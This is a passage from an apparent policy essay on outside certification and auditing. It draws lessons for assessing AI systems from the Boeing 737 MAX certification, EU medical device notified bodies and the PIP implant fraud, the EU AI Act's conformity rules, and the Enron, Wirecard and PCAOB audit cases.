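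The danger of a false activation depended on how quickly the pilot reacted. Boeing put the typical reaction time at about four seconds, as did federal guidance. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in updates until 2018. Several authorised representatives knew about it, but none told the FAA, since no rule required them to. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny. After the crashes, the FAA's acting head acknowledged that it should have been classed as one.

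Some of Boeing's staff raised relevant concerns about MCAS. In December 2015, a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A representative also questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design broke no requirement. The House Transportation Committee found that the representatives had not taken these concerns to the FAA.

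On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. This may well be true. A review panel that the FAA commissioned found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in the agency in fragments, so few people could see its implications. The panel also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change.

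The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft that March.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AIN, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). According to the audit, quoted in World of Aviation, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

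### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made the nose of a Lion Air MAX drop repeatedly on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain did not mention the fix in the log.

The next day, another crew took off in the same plane with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots struggled to raise it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

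The MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed within six minutes and killed 157 people, which brought the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no "noncompliances". If the review was right, a fully independent assessor who applied the same rules to the same documents might also have approved the aircraft.

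### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Two former managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The percentages measure perceptions, so they do not show how many certification decisions the pressure changed.

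The earlier inequality for a false pass, R > p × L, suggests why the pressure matters. For a representative, R is a salary and a career at Boeing. L includes the loss of FAA authority, but the agency seldom revokes it, and in one case took more than three years to do so.

In 2021 the FAA surveyed a small sample of Boeing's representatives, and 35% reported problems including pressure and hurdles to transparency, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Boeing then commissioned Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School to survey just over 1,000 of its representatives in 2022. The Spokesman-Review reports that 71% answered. Of those who answered, 24.1% had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

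Soltes said that about 20% of employees report such fears at a typical large multinational. This is somewhat reassuring about Boeing as an employer, but a level of fear that is normal in a company may be too high among staff who act for a regulator. The surveys differed in their questions and samples, so the fall from 29% to 24% is weak evidence of improvement.

The six questions show how little of the daily checking lay outside Boeing's control.

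| Question | Certification of the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The FAA, though Boeing wrote the plans for showing that it met the rules. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | Boeing appointed the representatives, with little FAA involvement. |
| Who pays? | Boeing paid the representatives. |
| What may the assessor see? | Representatives worked inside Boeing, while the FAA relied heavily on what they and the company passed on. |
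| Who controls publication? | Boeing and the FAA, until investigators obtained the internal documents. |
| Who must act on the result? | Boeing, which could not deliver the plane without the FAA's certificate. |

### The 2020 act and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, a manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change the plane's flight path without a pilot's command. Before delegating certain safety approvals, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each representative a company selects, and managers who interfere with the representatives' work can face fines. The FAA can still delegate approvals to manufacturers' own staff. In a statement from the House Transportation Committee (2021), aviation subcommittee chair Rick Larsen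 said the law addressed cultural and structural problems in the delegation programme.

The FAA's own tests also needed protection from Boeing. After the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. FAA staff signed the certificates instead, but in January 2024 a panel still blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA capped MAX production and sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged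 violations.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from Boeing's weeks and its own. On 20 July 2026, it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation, because it let the FAA compare results under Boeing's staff with results under its own. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and the FAA's announcement gave no defect figures. The trial also checked only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so the trial could not show whether Boeing's representatives would now catch a similar mistake. Boeing still cannot approve the designs of the forthcoming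 MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself, as View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* points out, but in May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's wider authorisation for three years.

### Does the safety record vindicate delegation?

There are good reasons not to conclude from the 737 MAX alone that delegating certification always fails. US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death. Over two decades, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%, and the FAA was delegating throughout. According to the aviation blog View from the Wing, the agency also could not reproduce Boeing's engineering organisation even if it wanted to.

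The record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It counts only US airlines, and both MAX crashes happened to foreign ones, so in May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head could still cite the single death. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also account for much of the record. Most of the aircraft in service during those years were designed before the 2009 changeover, under a system that gave representatives closer contact with the FAA. The House Transportation Committee notes that Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the newer system and that both were grounded, the 787 after battery fires in 2013. The committee did not examine other manufacturers, so the fault may lie more with Boeing than with the system.

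Public accident investigation probably explains part of the good record. A crash is hard to hide, and investigators outside the company examine the flight data and publish what they find, so other manufacturers and airlines can learn from it. In the inequality, p is high for a design fault that brings down an aircraft. But the investigation starts only after people have died, and a second plane can crash before anyone fixes the fault.

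Liability raises L because lawsuits and a long grounding cost a manufacturer far more than ordinary penalties do. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

But a large L deters only people who recognise the danger. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but noted that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Both crashes happened in much this way. Boeing's exposure to enormous losses did not deter an engineer who had described the accident in advance but thought it unlikely to matter.

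Someone outside the company therefore has to know enough to disagree, and heavy delegation can weaken that knowledge. Engineers who no longer do the detailed work become less able to judge it or to recognise which tasks the agency should keep. The FAA's review panel warned that the engineers who oversaw the MAX may have lacked technical insight because they had not been involved enough. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification by 60% and rely more on later audits, which the unions thought unlikely to find unsafe designs. A government that appointed AI companies' employees as its representatives would run the same risk, and might start with fewer experts of its own.

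Technical specialists also need the authority to make their judgments count. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. In an internal survey that only a quarter of the agency's safety staff answered, 56% of respondents from the certification branch thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

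## Medical devices: private certifiers chosen by the manufacturer

Boeing employees did most of the checking of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The European Union has separate companies check medical devices, but the manufacturer picks the company and pays its fees.

EU law calls these private certifiers notified bodies. A national authority examines each one and designates it to certify particular kinds of device. A manufacturer can hire any notified body with the right designation, including one in another EU country. If the device passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. Public agencies supervise the notified bodies and can take dangerous devices off the market but, unlike the FDA with drugs, they do not normally approve each device before sale.

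The amount of outside checking depends on the device's risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes four classes of device.

| Class | Risk | Example | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Sticking plaster | The manufacturer, which declares that the device meets the rules |
| IIa | Low to medium | Hearing aid | A notified body |
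| IIb | Medium to high | Infusion pump | A notified body |
| III | High | Breast implant | A notified body, in the most detail |

Some class I devices also need a notified body for one aspect. For a sterile dressing, for example, it checks the sterility.

### How industrial silicone got past the certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants, and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified them. PIP claimed to use an approved gel but filled many of the implants with industrial silicone to save money.

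TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the rules required the company to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. PIP gave TÜV's auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the approved gel, and hid all evidence of the unapproved gel. The auditors announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP time to prepare.

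A company that lies about its product can also falsify its records, so the auditors needed evidence that PIP had not written. They could have had a laboratory analyse some implants, or compared PIP's gel purchases with its output. That comparison could reveal the fraud even if every batch record looked perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each implant holds 300 grams of gel and the approved supplier sold PIP three tonnes in a year, enough for 10,000 implants. If PIP made 30,000, two-thirds of the gel must have come from somewhere else.

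France's medicines agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected PIP. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. TÜV Rheinland then suspended PIP's certificates.

Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims worldwide in the tens of thousands. The CE mark had helped PIP sell its implants in more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Many implants broke, and in some women the contents leaked into the lymph nodes or lungs.

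### Was the certifier liable?

PIP went bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women sought them from TÜV Rheinland, Courthouse News reports. The certifier had a serious defence, because French criminal courts had ruled that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. The court added that a notified body must act when it has evidence that a device may break the rules.

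French civil courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. One court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million to some 1,700 women, but an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ordered a retrial in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). The judges held that TÜV Rheinland's obligations required it to check the implants, according to a Reuters story in Physician's Weekly.

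In 2021 three appeals courts reached different results. The Versailles court sided with TÜV Rheinland. In a separate case, the court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the certifier to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. The judges thought it should have noticed the obvious mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants PIP made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris court rejected many of the claims but found the certifier partly liable.

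In May 2023 the Court of Cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its professional duties of checking and vigilance. It also overturned parts of the earlier judgments and sent the cases to an appeals court in Lyon. In its statement that day, TÜV Rheinland mentioned the overturned judgments and the transfer to Lyon but left out the confirmed failure. Some claimants had already lost for good, because the Versailles and Aix-en-Provence courts had ruled their claims inadmissible and the Court of Cassation rejected their appeals.

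On 29 January 2026, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Swissinfo reports that French courts had previously ordered only advance payments, pending medical assessments. The women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years.

These judgments do not show that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial gel, so the earlier inequality for a false pass does not quite fit this case. A certifier can avoid choosing between honesty and income by not looking very hard. Laboratory tests cost money, and a client who resents them can hire a less demanding certifier. If courts excuse certifiers for missing problems they did not look for, certifiers have little financial reason to investigate thoroughly.

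The 2023 ruling gives them one, but the final compensation payments began almost 16 years after the fraud came to light. At an interest rate of 5%, a bill paid 16 years later costs less than half as much in today's money. Liability would also deter a small certifier less, because it could not pay a bill of this size.

### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which closed several gaps that PIP had exploited. A notified body must visit the factory unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Manufacturers need stronger clinical evidence, and for certain high-risk devices a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of that evidence. The regulation also set stricter rules for designating and supervising notified bodies.

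| Question | Medical devices under the 2017 regulation |
|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The EU, with technical detail from standards organisations. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The manufacturer, from the designated notified bodies. |
| Who pays? | The manufacturer. |
| What may the assessor see? | The technical files, the factory and samples of the product, sometimes without warning. |
| Who controls publication? | Mostly the manufacturer and the notified body, though makers of high-risk devices must publish a safety summary. |
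| Who must act on the result? | The manufacturer, which cannot sell the device without a certificate. |

The regulation greatly improved what assessors could see, but left the manufacturer to choose and pay them.

The new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. They covered devices already on sale as well as new ones, so thousands of products needed new certificates when very few notified bodies had been designated to issue them. By December 2025, 51 bodies had been designated for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests such as HIV tests.

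A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose certifiers receive 1,000 applications a year and can just keep up. New rules then make each review take 50% longer, and certifiers that account for a fifth of total capacity fail to win designation. The rest can handle 533 applications a year (1,000 × 0.8 / 1.5). After two years, more than 900 applications are waiting, which would take the remaining certifiers well over a year to clear even if no new ones arrived.

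The EU responded by letting older devices stay on sale for longer. Their makers now have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the risk class, so some devices could be sold under the old rules more than 11 years after the EU adopted the new ones. A strict standard can protect patients less than a milder one that takes effect on time if there aren't enough people to apply it.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the regulation with stronger safety requirements and oversight. But it finds the costs disproportionate, particularly for small companies, which make up about 90% of the industry. Some manufacturers have withdrawn devices or delayed new ones. This harms patients, for example when a child with a rare disease needs a device that is no longer made.

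The Commission had too little data to fully quantify the costs and benefits. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 responses to its consultation on reform, and consumer organisations sent one. Manufacturers know what a certificate costs them, but patients whom the rules have spared a faulty implant don't know it, so they don't write to the Commission.

Licensing more certifiers would shorten the wait, but it might make them less independent. When every certifier has a queue of clients, losing one costs little, so R in the inequality is low and a certifier can be strict. If many certifiers compete for work, R rises again. The Commission's evaluation found that notified bodies already apply the rules differently, so a manufacturer may gain by shopping around. To prevent this in AI, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for hiring auditors and urge research into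 other ways of paying them.

### The proposed loosening

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that it expects to save more than €3 billion a year. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would review fewer technical files for medium-risk devices and could inspect manufacturers with no known safety problems every two years. They could also replace some factory visits with remote audits. At present they have to audit on site, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

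Given what happened at PIP, the most worrying change is that notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause". PIP's paperwork was in order, so it might have given no cause for a visit until its implants began to rupture. Random visits do not depend on a warning sign. If a factory had a 20% chance of a surprise visit each year, and each visit had a 50% chance of exposing a fraud, the chance of catching it would be 10% a year, or about 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The possibility of a visit may also deter some companies from attempting fraud.

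MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that notified bodies could concentrate on companies with a poor record or signs of trouble. This is sensible for routine faults, which tend to lead to complaints, but it protects less well against a company that falsifies its complaint records.

TÜV-Verband, the trade association for German testing companies, objects in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that largely abolishing unannounced audits would endanger patients. Its members would lose work if there were fewer audits, so they too have an interest in the outcome, but the objection is probably right.

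Some of the Commission's proposals would tighten supervision. Teams from several countries would help check each notified body at least every two years, although the full reassessment every five years would end. The Commission could also set notified bodies' fees, with discounts for small manufacturers. Fixed fees would stop certifiers competing on price, but they could still compete by being lenient. According to Teknologiateollisuus' *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*, large discounts might leave only a few big certifiers in business, because most of the notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized companies.

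None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's health committee backed the reform on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament plans to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states' governments would follow.

### The same scheme in the EU AI Act

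The EU borrowed notified bodies for its AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that the EU already regulates, or a safety component of one, or because the act lists its use as sensitive. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules and a code of practice.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
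|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | A notified body, though the provider may assess itself if it fully follows official EU standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

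AI in a regulated product does not automatically need an outside certifier. If the law on the product lets a manufacturer follow official standards and assess the product itself, the manufacturer can still do so after adding AI.

Most of the listed uses therefore get only a first-party check. A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can certify its own product, while a hearing aid maker has to hire a notified body. This is partly because the existing product laws already had certifiers, while hiring software had no comparable profession. But it means providers judge their own work even where the people affected have little chance of spotting a mistake.

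The dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would designate and supervise certifiers. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices five years earlier.

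To avoid another shortage, the amendment gives notified bodies that already certify regulated products 18 months in which they can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products without yet having a designation under the AI Act. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. The arrangement may help manufacturers who want to certify early, but notified bodies will need their new designations before demand peaks.

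Systems already on the market when the rules take effect can stay on it without a new assessment until their design changes significantly. The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant, as with the idea of an FDA for AI.

The proposed reform of the device rules would help with this problem by letting a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on a change plan, a list of updates the manufacturer may make without further approval. For software that reads X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on new images as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images stays above an agreed level. The notified body would still need to keep some of the test images secret, or the manufacturer could tune the software to pass.

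Medical AI may soon leave the AI Act's main regime. The Commission wants to move medical devices to the part of the act where most requirements come through product-specific law, as the July amendment did for machinery. It also wants to put some medical software in a lower risk class, which could mean less outside checking. The health committee supports removing the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law, and wants the Commission to write AI rules specifically for devices. On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. How much protection patients lose will depend on the device-specific rules, which the Commission has not yet written.

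## Company accounts and credit ratings: when the party being judged pays the judge

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books and the agencies that rate their bonds, much as European manufacturers choose and pay the certifiers of their medical devices. Finance has used this model for decades, so there is far more evidence on how it affects the verdicts. For a few years in the 1970s, one large rating agency charged the companies it rated while its main rival still charged investors.

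### What an audit promises

A company's managers write its accounts. An outside accounting firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to affect an investor's decisions. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not proof that nobody has committed fraud.

Auditors cannot check every transaction, so they work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and decide how large an error must be to matter, often about 5% of pre-tax profit. They test internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment, and examine a sample of transactions. They also ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly.

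If 1% of a company's invoices are fake, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But the auditor also has to recognise the fake, which is harder if the manager who invented the sale also forged a contract for it. A clean audit opinion is therefore better evidence against honest mistakes than against determined fraud.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

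Enron, a Houston energy trading company, ranked seventh among US companies by reported revenue in 2001, the year it went bankrupt. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so its staff were checking controls their own colleagues helped run.

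Enron hid debts and inflated its profits by trading with partnerships, several of which its chief financial officer ran. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such a partnership's debts out of its accounts if an outside investor put up at least 3% of the capital and bore the risk of losing it. For a partnership called Chewco, 3% came to about $11.5 million. Enron-linked cash turned out to back more than half of that, so Chewco failed the test. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and other items, which cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

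An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and some of the finance chief's partnerships. The auditors could not later object to these deals without rejecting arrangements their own firm had helped design. Andersen replied that Enron had withheld important documents about Chewco, which may well be true, but an auditor can be deceived by its client and also be reluctant to look for problems.

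Andersen's 1997 audit of Enron shows how leniency can enter through an ordinary judgment. Andersen found errors of $51 million and asked Enron to correct them, but Enron refused. The errors came to almost half of Enron's $105 million profit that year, yet Andersen decided that they were immaterial. It reasoned that 1997 was an unusually bad year and compared the errors with a "normalised" profit, of which they were less than 8%. An auditor could defend that method in good faith, but it also gave the client the result it wanted.

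Some people inside Andersen objected to Enron's accounting. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, disagreed with several of Enron's treatments. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron matters.

After US regulators began asking about Enron in October 2001, Andersen staff shredded large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Clients had been leaving for months by then, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. By then the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

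### What Sarbanes–Oxley separated

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after another huge accounting fraud came to light at the telephone company WorldCom. The act bars auditors from selling certain services to companies whose accounts they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. It still allows tax advice if the client's board approves.

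The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A board committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its fee, rather than the managers who wrote the accounts. An audit firm cannot take the job if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the past year. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the internal controls.

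These rules removed some of the conflict of interest, but the company still pays its auditor. At Enron, they would have eliminated much of the $27 million in non-audit fees but none of the $25 million in audit fees. Only the partner has to change, so an accounting firm can keep the same client for decades. The EU generally requires large companies to change firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. The US audit regulator considered a similar rule in 2011 but dropped it after companies and accountants objected.

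The reason for the ban on consulting also applies to AI. An assessor that helps a provider design its safeguards and later certifies them would be checking its own work, as Andersen did when it advised Enron on Chewco and then audited Enron's accounts.

### Checking the auditors

Sarbanes–Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits at random but most because they look risky, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). They then review the auditor's working papers.

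The figure that gets the most attention is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections carried out in 2025.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
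| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB found that evidence was missing in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across firms of all sizes. These rates probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors look for problems. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, also points out that the inspections measure compliance with standards and do not fully assess a firm. Still, the firms had already signed these audits, and it took an outside inspector to find the gaps in evidence.

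The recent improvement may be partly real. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains all of the improvement. Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17%. The odds of a fall as large as EY's happening by chance are about 1 in 6,000.

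The timing also looks odd. A year earlier, the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day. This time it dated two in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. Firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication, so Kramer suspects the board removed some findings. The PCAOB's new chair is a retired EY partner, and the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, is a former EY partner. Kramer admits this is speculation. The law keeps the process confidential, and there is no public record of whether either official stepped aside from decisions about EY.

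There is some evidence on the other side. Kramer's trend starts in 2022, close to the worst point. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8% is not so unusual. The calculation about chance also assumes that inspectors chose similar audits in both years. If they picked easier ones in 2025, the rate would fall even if the auditors had not changed and nobody had interfered with the findings. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and that is a serious weakness in a system meant to help them decide whom to trust.

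Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on money from the audit firms it inspects. The fee totals $306 million in 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*. The income that the assessor would lose by giving an honest verdict, R in the inequality for a false pass, is therefore close to zero. Pressure can instead come from the SEC. It appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026).

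In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and approved a budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board voted to cut its own members' pay by roughly half and to shrink its staff.

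Oversight of auditors is loosening too. In 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its fines for auditing failures had already fallen sharply in 2025 (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025*). It still does enforcement work, though, and in November it reorganised its investigators into five specialised units, including one for the largest firms' global networks (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

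The SEC also wants fewer companies to need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Its May 2026 proposal would exempt about 81% of reporting companies, which make up only about 6.5% of the market by value, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* (2026). The saving may be reasonable, since small companies find the check expensive and most investors' money is in other companies.

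A back-check also works only if the assessor cannot predict it. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some from former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. They then reviewed and changed the working papers for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. The PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would need to guard against similar leaks.

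### What Wirecard's auditor did not ask

Wirecard, a German payments company, entered the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020, after EY had approved its accounts for about ten years, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

The money was supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, without checking with the Singapore bank. When EY insisted on better evidence for the 2019 audit, two Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forgeries.

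EY said that even a very thorough audit may miss a conspiracy to forge records. That fairly describes reasonable assurance, but asking a bank whether it holds the money is one of the most basic steps in an audit. TÜV Rheinland made a similar mistake with PIP's breast implants when it relied on the manufacturer's own records of the gel.

The *Financial Times* had published doubts about Wirecard's accounts for years, so the company's auditor, EY, had public warnings to follow up. But Germany's financial regulator responded to the reporting in 2019 by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

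German law also limited an auditor's liability for negligence at a listed company to €4 million per audit, which kept much of L, the cost of exposure in the inequality, low. In 2021 Germany raised the limit to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. In 2023 the country's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and, probably more damagingly, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other important clients.

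### How the issuers came to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade how likely a borrower (the issuer) is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. A higher grade lets the issuer pay less interest. Many pension funds and insurers can hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a one-step downgrade can stop a company from selling bonds to them.

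Investors originally paid for credit ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites earlier work that attributes the change to the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on to people who had not paid. Publishing ratings for free solved this problem, but the agencies then needed someone other than investors to pay.

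Audits and ratings share the same source of money but differ on most of the other five questions.

| Question | US company audits | Ratings of US corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Standard-setting bodies under the SEC's supervision. | Each agency, for its own ratings. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | Independent directors of the company. | The issuer decides whom to pay, but Moody's and S&P rate almost every public bond anyway. |
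| Who pays? | The company. | The issuer. |
| What may the assessor see? | The books, the staff and outside confirmations. | Public accounts, plus private information if the issuer pays and shares it. |
| Who controls publication? | The company must publish the opinion, and the PCAOB publishes part of each inspection. | The agency. |
| Who must act on the result? | The company, which needs an audit to stay listed. | Investors whose rules refer to ratings. |

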